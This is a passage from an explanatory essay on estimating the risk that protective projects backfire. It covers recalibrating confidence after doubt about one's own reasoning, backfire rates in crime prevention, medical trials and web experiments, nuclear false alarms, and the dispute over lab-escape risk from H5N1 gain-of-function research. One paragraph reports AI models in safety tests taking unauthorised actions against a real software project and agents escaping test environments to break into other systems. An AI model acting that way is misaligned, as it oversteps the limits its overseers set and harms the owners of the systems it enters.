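| 100 | 0.6% | 16% | 90% |
| Without end | 0 | 0 | 90% |

If the doubts are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, each half the size of the one before, belief never falls below about 90.3%. In general, belief levels off above zero exactly when the doubts add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%. The doubts in this example add up to 10%. Doubts of 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 and so on also keep getting smaller, but their total grows without limit, so belief falls toward zero.

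Nothing guarantees that a real person's doubts will shrink fast enough, so the series shows only that the regress need not destroy belief. A better reason for ignoring most of the regress is that the evidence soon runs out. In Roush's example, a person checks their record and lowers their confidence from 95% to 80%. To check the 80%, they need the record of earlier occasions on which they started at 95% and corrected to 80%. Each further check needs a still smaller set of cases, and Roush suspects that in practice the data often run out after the first step. Each round of second-guessing concerns a different and rarer kind of judgment, although people who second-guess themselves endlessly think they are repeating the same question. Millican goes further and denies any obligation to iterate, because confidence in an equation should depend on one's record with equations, not on one's record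 of judging that record. Hume expected people to stop after a correction or two because they got tired, and Roush's account implies that they would usually be right to stop.

### Doubting the method

The argument-failure method is itself an argument, and could be wrong. Ord and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with a calculation. In their example a report put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and they raised it to one in a million. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that the right course is to take the report at face value. The estimate becomes

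0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million. This is a tenth of the revised figure but still a hundred times the report's. Even a reader who was 99% sure that the method was wrong would end up at about one in 90 million, eleven times the report's figure.

The calculation works because the larger estimate largely determines the average even when it gets little weight, which also makes this kind of reasoning easy to abuse. Anyone can claim that a project has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending the world, and argue that a listener who gives this claim only a 0.1% chance of being right should still accept a risk of one in 100,000. The listener therefore needs some reason to give the claim even a 0.1% chance. Ord and colleagues can offer a reason for theirs, since the formula follows from the axioms of probability and safety arguments do fail. But they consider only one way they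 could be wrong, which is that the report was right. Their estimate of one in a million also depends on a guess about how likely disaster is if the safety argument fails, and a much lower guess would bring the estimate close to the report's figure.

### The pilot short of oxygen

Hume was concerned with human fallibility in general, but people are usually unsettled by more specific evidence about their own reasoning, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example. A pilot called Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised aeroplane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges, does the sums and concludes that she has. She is right, and her evidence supports the conclusion to 99%. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen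 that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Should she still be 99% confident?

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people with reason to doubt their own reasoning should become less confident, even if that reasoning was perfect. In one of Christensen's cases, experimenters slip someone a drug that severely impairs logical reasoning in 80% of people without their noticing. The subject has solved a simple puzzle correctly and is immune to the drug. Christensen asks whether it would be acceptable for the subject, in the same state, to work out a drug dose for a critically ill patient without having anyone check it, and it plainly wouldn't be. The subject also can't argue "my answer is correct,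 the drug makes people give wrong answers, so I must be immune", because people badly affected by the drug insist on their immunity in the same way. The subject therefore has to set aside some good reasons, which Christensen accepts is a real loss.

People disagree about how far confidence should fall. Christensen has met some who think the subject should be no more than 20% confident, others who would stay fully confident, and others in between. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, explores the idea that people should treat their own beliefs like an instrument's readings, and trust them only as far as the instrument is reliable. Applied simply, this means Aisha should be 50% confident that she has enough fuel.

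Roush turned the idea into a rule for recalibration. Write P(q) for a person's confidence in a claim q, and PR for objective probability, which in practice people estimate from track records and similar evidence. Then

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

In words, if claims like this one are true with probability y when you are confident to degree x, your confidence should change from x to y. The rule follows from the principle that confidence should match known chances, so someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. If being 99% confident indicates that a claim has a 70% chance of being true, your confidence should be 70%. The original reasoning still counts because it determines x, which in turn determines y. The rule raises confidence when y is higher than x, as it is for habitually underconfident people.

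A pilot will rarely know y. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, therefore takes a pilot who knows only that half of the people at this altitude have hypoxia. If she is unaffected, her 99% stands. If she is affected, she has no idea how far off she is or in which direction, so Roush uses the average of all the possibilities, 50%:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%

Raising the chance of impairment to 70% lowers the result to about 65%. These figures are higher than Aisha's 50% because half of the pilots in her position get the *wrong answer*, whereas half of those in Roush's example are *impaired*, and some impaired pilots will still be right. People who cite failure rates against their opponents often confuse being impaired with being wrong.

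### Following the evidence anyway

Other philosophers think Aisha should stay at 99%, because her gauges still support the conclusion and she read them correctly. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio developed the most thorough version of this view in 2014, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows that version closely. Suppose we adopt a rule for giving up conclusions when we have reason to doubt our reasoning. We could get reason to doubt that rule too, and would then need another rule for when to give it up. Either this goes on for ever, much like Hume's regress, or we reach a rule that no doubt can overturn. But if we accept such a rule, it could just as well be the ordinary one of believing what the evidence supports.

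Philosophers disagree about what Aisha should think of her own reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio and others allow her to be confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence may well not support this. Others, called "steadfast", think she should dismiss the worry about hypoxia altogether. Sophie Horowitz objects that the first position would let Aisha establish her own reliability without any independent evidence. On each flight she could note that she had concluded there was enough fuel, and that there was enough fuel (since she believes it), and count this as a success. She could do this for a dozen flights and credit herself with a perfect record without ever checking the tank.

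Recalibration also has drawbacks. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, Anton by reasoning well and Ana by reasoning badly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the simple thermometer rule, each becomes 60% confident in their own answer, so Anton gets no credit for reasoning better. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz proposed that both should be 60% confident in whichever conclusion the evidence supports. But as Roush points out, Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence.

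The steadfast answer seems to have the same trouble, at least as a guide to action. Aisha can't use the advice "Stay confident if you have read the evidence correctly", because she would feel that she had read it correctly in either case. Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10:00, even though leaving at 10:30 would be the better plan if they could stick to it. Similarly, believing what the evidence supports may be the best plan for anyone who carries it out perfectly, while recalibrating is the best plan for people who know that they might not. Lasonen-Aarnio has since conceded a related point, that a pilot who ignores the altimeter shows a disposition that will serve her badly in the long run, even though she may be following her evidence.

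Philosophers who favour giving way to this kind of doubt must also doubt their own theory, because able colleagues reject it. Christensen, who thinks people should usually become less confident when equally good judges disagree with them, admitted to 3:16 AM that he was probably slightly more sure of that view than the view itself allows. Aisha can treat the dispute much as Ord and colleagues treat doubts about their method. If she gives a 20% chance to the view that her confidence should drop to 50%, and 80% to the view that it should stay at 99%, the average is 89.2%. Her chance of running out of fuel over the Pacific is then nearly 11% instead of 1%. Not everyone in the debate would accept averaging over theories of rationality in this way, but Aisha still has to decide whether to turn back.

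### What a campaigner should do with the news

Suppose a campaigner is 90% confident that a project will lower the risk of a catastrophe, then learns that only 60% of past campaigners with the same confidence were right. (These figures are invented; real ones have to come from the record of past projects.) Under Roush's rule, the campaigner should become 60% confident. The estimated chance that the project won't lower the risk rises from 10% to 40%, which could easily change the decision. If only 30% of such campaigners had been right, the campaigner should think that the project probably won't lower the risk.

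Lasonen-Aarnio's view, by contrast, implies that a campaigner who has assessed the evidence correctly may stay at 90%, whatever happened to the others, and that one who has assessed it badly should never have been at 90%. This may be true, but both campaigners will believe they assessed it correctly. Thiel's reply to Douthat, that he obviously didn't think he was hastening the Antichrist, has the same weakness as the claim to be immune to the drug.

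Some claims to be an exception are legitimate. Aisha could measure her blood oxygen with a finger oximeter, which would give her evidence that her own sums can't provide. She could also radio her readings to someone on the ground, whose reasoning is unaffected by the altitude. Likewise, a campaigner can cite successful forecasts on other questions or the independent verdict of a competent person. Saying that they have thought very carefully isn't enough, unless careful campaigners turn out to have a better record than others.

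The critic also has to give evidence, because "You might be wrong" is true of everybody, the critic included. According to the Encyclopedia, Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two versions of the demand for independent evidence. In one, people must give up a belief unless they have independent reason to trust themselves, and in the other, only if they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. Vavova and Christensen argue that the first leads to scepticism about nearly everything and the second doesn't. A campaigner can therefore reasonably ask for the failure rate and the cases behind it. If the critic has only a vague "often", the campaigner has to average over the possibilities, as Roush's pilot does. For example, if the campaigner has an even chance of being unreliable, and unreliable campaigners are right half the time, 90% confidence falls to 70%.

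How the other campaigns failed also matters. If most of the failed campaigns had no effect, their record is a reason to expect less benefit, but hardly a reason to expect a backfire. The same failure rate is much more alarming if the failed campaigns usually made things worse. Past opponents' records matter too. If they were wrong more often than their confidence implied, a critic who is 90% sure that the project will do harm also has to become less confident.

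## What past failures of protective projects show

Planners usually start with an inside estimate of a project's risk, which they work out from the project's details. Those details rarely include whatever will go wrong, so a useful check is an outside estimate, a probability based on how similar projects have turned out. To make one, a planner chooses a reference class (a set of past cases that resemble the project), counts how many of them backfired, and adjusts the result for what is known about the current project.

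Observers can rarely tell what an attempt to prevent a global catastrophe achieved, so the best figures come from fields with lower stakes, where researchers can compare people who received an intervention with similar people who didn't.

### Programmes to prevent crime

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) was the first systematic count of crime-prevention programmes that increased crime. It used 15 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which collects evaluations of social programmes. The reviews covered 574 studies, all of which compared a treated group with a control group, though not all assigned the groups at random. Of 645 measured effects on offending, 232 (36%) were clear improvements, 391 (61%) showed no clear effect either way, and 22 (3.4%) were statistically significant harms. Each harm came from a different study, so about one study in 26 found that the programme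 had increased offending.

The share of studies that found harm varied a lot between types of programme. None of the 57 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for offenders found harm, while 5 of the 32 studies of boot camps did. The share was highest for Scared Straight, which tries to frighten teenagers in trouble away from crime by having them visit a prison and meet the inmates. Two of its seven studies found harm.

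Someone planning another Scared Straight programme therefore has two rates to choose from, 3.8% for crime prevention in general and 29% for this programme. The general rate rests on hundreds of studies, but nearly all of them tested something else. The specific rate is more relevant, but seven studies are very few. A common compromise is to treat the general rate as if it were some number of earlier studies of the programme itself. If the planner counts it as 26 studies, one of them harmful, and then adds the seven real ones, the estimate is

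(1 + 2) / (26 + 7) = 9.1%

The same starting point gives 1 / (26 + 57) = 1.2% for cognitive behavioural therapy. The calculation is a simple case of Bayes' theorem. The planner should first remove a programme's own studies from the general rate, but here that makes little difference. The figure of 26 depends on a judgement about how much programmes differ. A planner who thinks they differ greatly might give the general rate the weight of only about five studies, which raises the estimate for Scared Straight to 18%.

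The chance that Scared Straight does harm is much higher than 18%, which is only the chance that another study would find *clear* harm. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* reviewed nine randomised trials, with 946 young people in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. In the seven trials whose official records of later offending could be combined, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among those who visited a prison (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 40 in every 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, about 53 would offend after the visit. The odds remained higher when the reviewers excluded a trial with poor randomisation (1.47), a trial that had lost many of its participants (1.96), or both (1.68). So the programme very probably increases crime, although most of the trials were too small to show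 this individually.

Small studies thus miss real harms, but chance also produces false findings of harm. If none of the programmes had any effect, the usual significance test would still class about 2.5% of the results as harmful, or 16 out of 645. Even if all 232 improvements were real, chance could account for about ten of the 22 harmful results. Welsh and Rocque accept that they can't rule out sampling error where only a small share of a programme's studies found harm.

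Where the planner looks for cases also matters, because 15 of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports. A planner who read only journals would have missed them. The count leaves out the best-known harmful programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, because none of the 15 reviews covered it. The criminologist Joan McCord found that programme's harm by following up the participants after thirty years, whereas most evaluators stop after six or twelve months.

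Adjusting the estimate for a project's particular features can also go wrong. A feature should raise the estimate only if it is more common among failures than among successes, and studying failures alone can't show that. McCord thought that programmes backfire when they put delinquents together in groups, where they encourage each other. All four of the harmful juvenile programmes that Welsh and Rocque could classify worked in groups, but so did many of the successful ones.

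### Medical treatments and website changes

Medical trials provide more cases, and public funders often publish the results whatever the outcome. Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, classified 85 comparisons from 51 trials funded by a British public programme. The new treatment was significantly worse than the old one in 5% of comparisons and significantly better in 19%. For 654 comparisons from US National Cancer Institute trials, the figures were 7% and 27%.

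In *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (2012), Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues combined these two series with two others, for a total of 743 trials and 297,744 patients. They looked at the direction of every result, however small the difference, and found that a little under half of new treatments did worse than established ones. So the share of new treatments that do worse is about 5% if we count only the harms that a trial can demonstrate, and nearly 50% if we count every unfavourable result, including those due to chance.

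We shouldn't assume that the near-even split holds in other fields. Doctors are supposed to run a randomised trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better, which excludes treatments that are obviously good or bad. Under that rule, we would expect about half of the new treatments in trials to do worse even if most medical ideas were terrible. Results also vary with who funds the trial. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the new treatment came out ahead in 56% of trials with public or charitable funding and 74% of company-funded trials. Results vary with the trial's purpose too. Some trials test only whether a new treatment is *not much worse* than the old one, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to take. In *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials*, the new treatment was significantly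 worse in 22 of 182 such comparisons, or 12%.

The highest measured rate of backfiring comes from software. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments that showed a changed web page to some users, chosen at random, and the old page to others. Each change was meant to improve a measure its designers had picked, such as clicks or searches. About a third of the changes improved it, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse, though all had passed internal review. Microsoft staff were also bad at judging which changes had worked. More than 200 people entered a quiz about eight past experiments, which asked whether the first version had won, the second had won or there was no difference. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would have given about 2.7.

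| Reference class | Results counted | Clearly worse | Clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-prevention programmes | 645 | 3% | 36% |
| New treatments, British public trials | 85 | 5% | 19% |
| New treatments, US cancer trials | 654 | 7% | 27% |
| New treatments, "not much worse" trials | 182 | 12% | 15% |
| Microsoft website changes | dozens | about 33% | about 33% |

The web experiments in this table found harm ten times as often as the crime-prevention studies, but much of that difference probably comes from the size of the experiments. One test on Microsoft's MSN home page detected a 0.35% drop in the click rate, whereas a crime-prevention study with a few hundred participants would miss a change many times larger. Microsoft's teams also tended to test the ideas they were unsure about. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since Amazon tested nearly every new feature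 and still had a success rate below 50%. Success rates also depend on how much room a product has for improvement. The team at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported in 2013 that fewer than a third of ideas worked there, because engineers had already optimised the product heavily.

All of these rates measure whether a project made its target better or worse, not by how much. A 5% chance that a project makes its target worse is not a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe, because most of these harms were small and somebody caught them. But even small harms can take a long time to catch without a controlled test, and a project to prevent a catastrophe usually lacks one. When Microsoft's Office Online site replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, it lost over 80% of its responses, and the company took eight months to notice, analyse and replace the change.

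### Failures in preventing catastrophes

Nobody has a comparable count for projects meant to prevent catastrophes, but some cases are well documented. The nuclear powers built early-warning systems so that an enemy couldn't destroy their weapons in a surprise attack, which was supposed to make such an attack pointless. But a false alarm could start a war. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American displays as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin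 with only five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

These alarms show that early warning can cause the war it is meant to prevent, but not that it raised the overall risk of war. Without early warning, each side might have kept its forces on a more dangerous footing or been more tempted to strike first. The alarms are evidence about P(C | project), but the baseline risk has to be estimated from other evidence.

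The Soviet RYAN programme is a better candidate for a true backfire. In 1981 the KGB (the Soviet security service) and Soviet military intelligence began searching worldwide for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Many didn't believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation. In November 1983, while NATO was rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert.

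RYAN, which was supposed to give Soviet leaders early warning of a war, had therefore made them more likely to expect one when none was coming. However, historians disagree about how frightened those leaders were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, told the West about the programme, which seems to have helped persuade Western leaders that Soviet fears were genuine. If that made Western leaders more careful, RYAN may have had a benefit that Moscow didn't intend.

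The backfire rate also depends on what counts as a single case, as the first polio vaccine shows. In April 1955, just after the United States licensed the vaccine, Cutter Laboratories in California released batches that still contained live virus. They gave about 40,000 children polio, mostly in a mild form, paralysed around 200 people and killed ten. Although these batches clearly backfired, the vaccination programme as a whole did not, since American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Someone compiling a reference class could record this as one harmful product, one successful programme with an accident, or a few bad batches among many good ones.

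More cases have come recently from safety tests of AI systems, which developers and governments run to discover dangerous behaviour before it does damage. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an investigation of one of its own tests, in which a model had taken unauthorised actions against a real software project outside the test. The institute found that no harm had resulted. In December, Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. A break-in harms the system's owner, although the harm is far smaller than the disasters the tests are meant to prevent. To decide whether testing has raised or lowered the total risk, we would need to know what the same models would have done if companies had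 released them untested.

These cases are good evidence about how protective projects backfire but poor evidence about how often they do. People remember all of them because something alarming happened, and nobody has a comparable list of uneventful projects from which to calculate a rate.

### When one failure outweighs many successes

Even a complete count of backfires could mislead, because it gives each one the same weight. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, believe that benefits have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extremely good projects account for much of the total. *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea's critique of the movement, argues that the reasons for believing this apply equally to harms. If so, a class of projects can be harmful overall even though nearly all the projects in it help.

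Suppose that 99 projects out of 100 each save 1,000 lives and the other one kills 200,000 people. The backfire rate is only 1%, but together the projects cause 101,000 more deaths than they prevent. A researcher who examined 20 of them at random would have an 80% chance of missing the harmful one, and would probably recommend more projects of the same kind.

One of their arguments is that a project's effect is the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches, how often it works and how much difference it makes. Multiplying many independent factors tends to give a few results that are far larger than the rest. Multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so a project can only do harm if at least one factor can turn negative, as when a prison visit makes a teenager more likely to offend. The other factors then magnify the harm as they would a benefit, so a harmful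 programme that reaches a million teenagers does ten times the damage of one that reaches 100,000. But harmful programmes should grow less often than helpful ones if anybody is checking the results. The argument is therefore strongest in fields where feedback is poor, which include most catastrophe prevention.

Their crowding-out argument is more original. If a newcomer fails after displacing somebody who would have achieved a very valuable goal, the loss is as large as the gain from success would have been. In a small example, several people told 80,000 Hours that they hadn't started a local effective altruism group because one already existed, and the existing group then became inactive.

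This does show that harms can be as large as benefits, but how likely are they? Let s be the newcomer's chance of success, q the chance that another team would succeed if left alone, and d the chance that the newcomer puts that team off. If these are independent, then

chance of a gain = s × (1 − q)

chance of a loss = (1 − s) × d × q

because a gain requires that the newcomer succeeds where the other team would have failed, and a loss requires that the newcomer fails after putting off a team that would have succeeded. Here are three cases, all with a 50% chance of putting the other team off:

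| Newcomer's chance of success | Other team's chance of success | Chance of a gain | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2% | 4.9% | about 1% |

Crowding out makes the project harmful on balance only in the second case, where the newcomer is much worse than the team it displaces. In this model, a newcomer at least as likely to succeed as the other team can never do net harm by crowding it out. The danger is also small when hardly anyone else would have succeeded, as in the third case. The real loss may be smaller still, because a discouraged team can do other useful work or return to the problem later. So the argument establishes that, for a given goal, the largest possible harm is as great as the largest possible benefit, but not that large harms are as likely as large benefits. Harms larger than the value of the goal would have to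 come about in other ways, such as through an accident or a war.

The medical trials partly test the idea. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that the effects of new treatments were spread fairly symmetrically around zero, which supports the claim that harms can be about as large as benefits. But few treatments were substantially better than the old ones, so there is little sign of a heavy tail in either direction. Trials are poorly suited to finding one, though, because researchers can stop a trial when patients start doing badly, and a treatment with an enormous benefit may not need a trial at all. There are also too few trials. If one treatment in 1,000 were a disaster, a set of 743 would still have about a 48% chance of containing none. A heavy tail of harms is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it.

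### Events that have never happened

An outside estimate is weakest for an event with no precedent, such as human extinction or an accidental nuclear war. If a planner finds 50 similar projects, none of which caused a catastrophe, that record is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any risk from zero to nearly 6% per project. The planner can get a single number with the method used for Scared Straight, but the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point. Starting from one catastrophe in two imaginary projects, a traditional way to represent ignorance, gives an estimate of 1/52, or about 1.9%. Starting from one in 1,000 imaginary projects gives 1/1,050, or about 0.1%. The first estimate is about twenty times the second, and the 50 real projects provide little evidence about which starting point is better.

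The planner also has to decide which past projects count as similar. A new missile-warning system belongs to at least three classes: warning systems, which have so far produced false alarms but no war; large military software projects, which often malfunction; and measures to strengthen deterrence, whose effects experts dispute. A narrower class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases, and for something truly new the narrowest class contains only the project itself. Advocates and critics can each choose a class that suits them without misreporting any case. When the risk is extinction, even a long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about colliders, nobody would be left to record a failure.

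A planner can get a little further by dividing the route to the catastrophe into steps and finding a reference class for each. No false alarm has ever started a nuclear war, but false alarms have happened, and in some cases officers passed them on or crews prepared to respond. If, for illustration, a warning system produces a serious false alarm every five years and one in 200 of those would lead to a launch, the risk is 0.1% a year. The planner can estimate the frequency of false alarms from records. The chance that one leads to a launch is still a guess, and it probably varies, because a false alarm is much more dangerous during a crisis than on a quiet day.

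## How two sides estimated the risk of flu virus experiments

Virologists and their critics have both estimated the chance that certain flu experiments would start a pandemic. Both sides started from the same records and broke the path from experiment to pandemic into steps, but their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

In 2012 two research teams, one of them led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, published work on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 only occasionally passes from birds to humans, and rarely between humans, but it is often deadly. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) counts 453 deaths among 859 human cases since 2003. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could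 become capable of causing a pandemic, so that health officials could recognise dangerous strains and prepare for them. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape and cause a pandemic.

Flu researchers stopped the work voluntarily from January 2012 to February 2013. In October 2014, the US government paused its own funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, usually called gain-of-function research. The pause followed accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories (Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Some scientists agreed that somebody should assess the risks but opposed a pause in the meantime because it would cost laboratories money and damage careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, replied that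 the pause affected only 18 of more than 250 federally funded projects on these viruses. They wanted the work to wait until people with no stake in the outcome had quantified the risk, and they showed how this might be done.

### Estimates from laboratory records

Lipsitch and Inglesby started with infections reported between 2004 and 2010 by American laboratories that worked with pathogens on a list of especially dangerous ones. Four people were infected in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate for level 3 is probably higher, because the total also includes time from laboratories at levels 2 and 4, and separate figures weren't public.

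The next step is the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. One simulation put this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. The risk of a pandemic is then

0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

For the death toll, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people, as earlier flu pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% was roughly the death rate among known human cases of H5N1, and the 1% was for a much weakened virus. That makes 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, or an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million per laboratory-year. (These are the corrected figures. The original article contained an arithmetic mistake, and Lipsitch and Inglesby published an erratum.)

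They also gave reasons the risk might be lower or higher. Most flu laboratories take more precautions than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But records from one US research institute suggested a rate of about 1% per full-time *worker* per year, and countries with laxer standards might take up the work.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, had used the same 0.2% a few months earlier to estimate the risk from the whole field. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is

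1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

They put the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic at 1% to 30%, which makes the risk of a pandemic over the ten years 0.2% to 5%. Their headline figure was 27%, however, because their worst case raised the annual chance of an escape from one laboratory from 0.2% to 2.4%. The higher rate came from an official assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of a foot-and-mouth outbreak at about 70% over 50 years. Foot-and-mouth is a disease of livestock, so this is a poor guide to how often flu researchers infect themselves. Officials later cut the 70% to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the new figure, partly because the officials had been too optimistic about human error and had mishandled how one failure can depend on another.

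### Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory

In January 2015, Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that the critics were judging his laboratory by the records of very different ones. He instead estimated the risk from the specifics of his own laboratory.

None of the infections in the American records involved a virus. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories for seven years, so Fouchier put the rate for viruses at less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten to allow for the airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs at Erasmus MC. He then assumed that vaccination prevents 65% of infections and that prompt treatment with an antiviral drug prevents 80% of the rest:

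1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per person per year

With ten people using the laboratory, this means one infection every million years.

For the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on, he took the critics' 5% to 60% and reduced it in three ways. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact instead of about 100. Finally he halved it, because the laboratory viruses spread less well between ferrets than pandemic flu does. The highest result is 3 in 100,000, so the chance of an infection that spreads to anyone else is

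10 × 10⁻⁷ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year

or once every 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. He thought a pandemic less likely still, because he doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread efficiently among people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, before rounding, is 0.12% per laboratory-year, about 40 million times Fouchier's. His assumptions account for the difference as follows:

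| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one viral infection, instead of four infections of any kind | 4 |
| Ten workers, instead of the average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Better cabinets, training and procedures | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff catch fewer infections | 2.9 |
| Drugs after an exposure prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 |
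| Quarantine removes nearly all contacts | 100 |
| The viruses spread less well than pandemic flu | 2 |
| All of these together | about 40 million |

The two sides' different readings of the records account for only a factor of 14 in the gap between their estimates. Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, which together divide the estimated risk by 100,000.

### The critics' reply and Fouchier's answer

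In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every row. By the usual statistical rule, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to three in 2,044, not just rates below one in 2,044. That upper limit is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace, and even it is too low, because many of those laboratories worked only with bacteria. Fouchier also counted some protection twice, since many workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. For some bird flu strains, no vaccine existed.

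They called the factor of ten for better procedures arbitrary. They thought the clinical evidence supported a 5- to 8-fold reduction in virus shedding, not a 100-fold one, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

That condition matters more than any single number in the table, because drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In the simulation that both sides cited, there was a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would. Suppose it is 5%. Then treatment and quarantine together can't reduce the chance of spread by more than a factor of 20, however well they work in the other 95% of cases, and Fouchier had divided by 10,000. Correcting this alone raises his estimate about 500 times, to once in 66 million years. (Vaccination might still reduce shedding in the unnoticed cases, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess was by less than half.)

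Some accidents bypass the safeguards. In three incidents that came to light in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) let samples containing anthrax, Ebola or H5N1 leave high-containment laboratories because they believed the samples were safe. Good safety cabinets and vaccinated staff at the first laboratory don't protect the people who receive such a sample. Fouchier answered that these incidents hadn't infected anyone, so he didn't see how they affected his calculation. But he was estimating how often rare infections happen, and near misses are some of the only evidence of that.

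Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted for the sake of argument Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years. With 30 laboratories working for ten years, the chance of an infection reaching the community is 0.03%. Klotz assumed that such an infection had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. That makes 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study on those terms. But Klotz had accepted only half of Fouchier's argument. If the chance of such an infection starting a pandemic is one in 100,000 instead of 10%, the expected toll falls from 14 deaths per laboratory per year to one death per laboratory about every 700 years.

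Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, complained that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%, and said that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30. He also said the critics presented apocalyptic death tolls as fact, though these were far higher than any flu pandemic had ever caused. He had argued earlier that the 60% death rate left out everyone whose infection was too mild to be reported. The critics never said how much safer his precautions made the laboratory, which he considered the key question.

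The last complaint is fair. Lipsitch and Inglesby left the adjustment to impartial assessors, but using 0.2% in the meantime effectively assumes that the extra precautions achieve nothing. Klotz did offer a guess of 0.02% per laboratory-year for a laboratory with rigorous practices. Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines were not always available, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the building.

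### What a reader should make of both numbers

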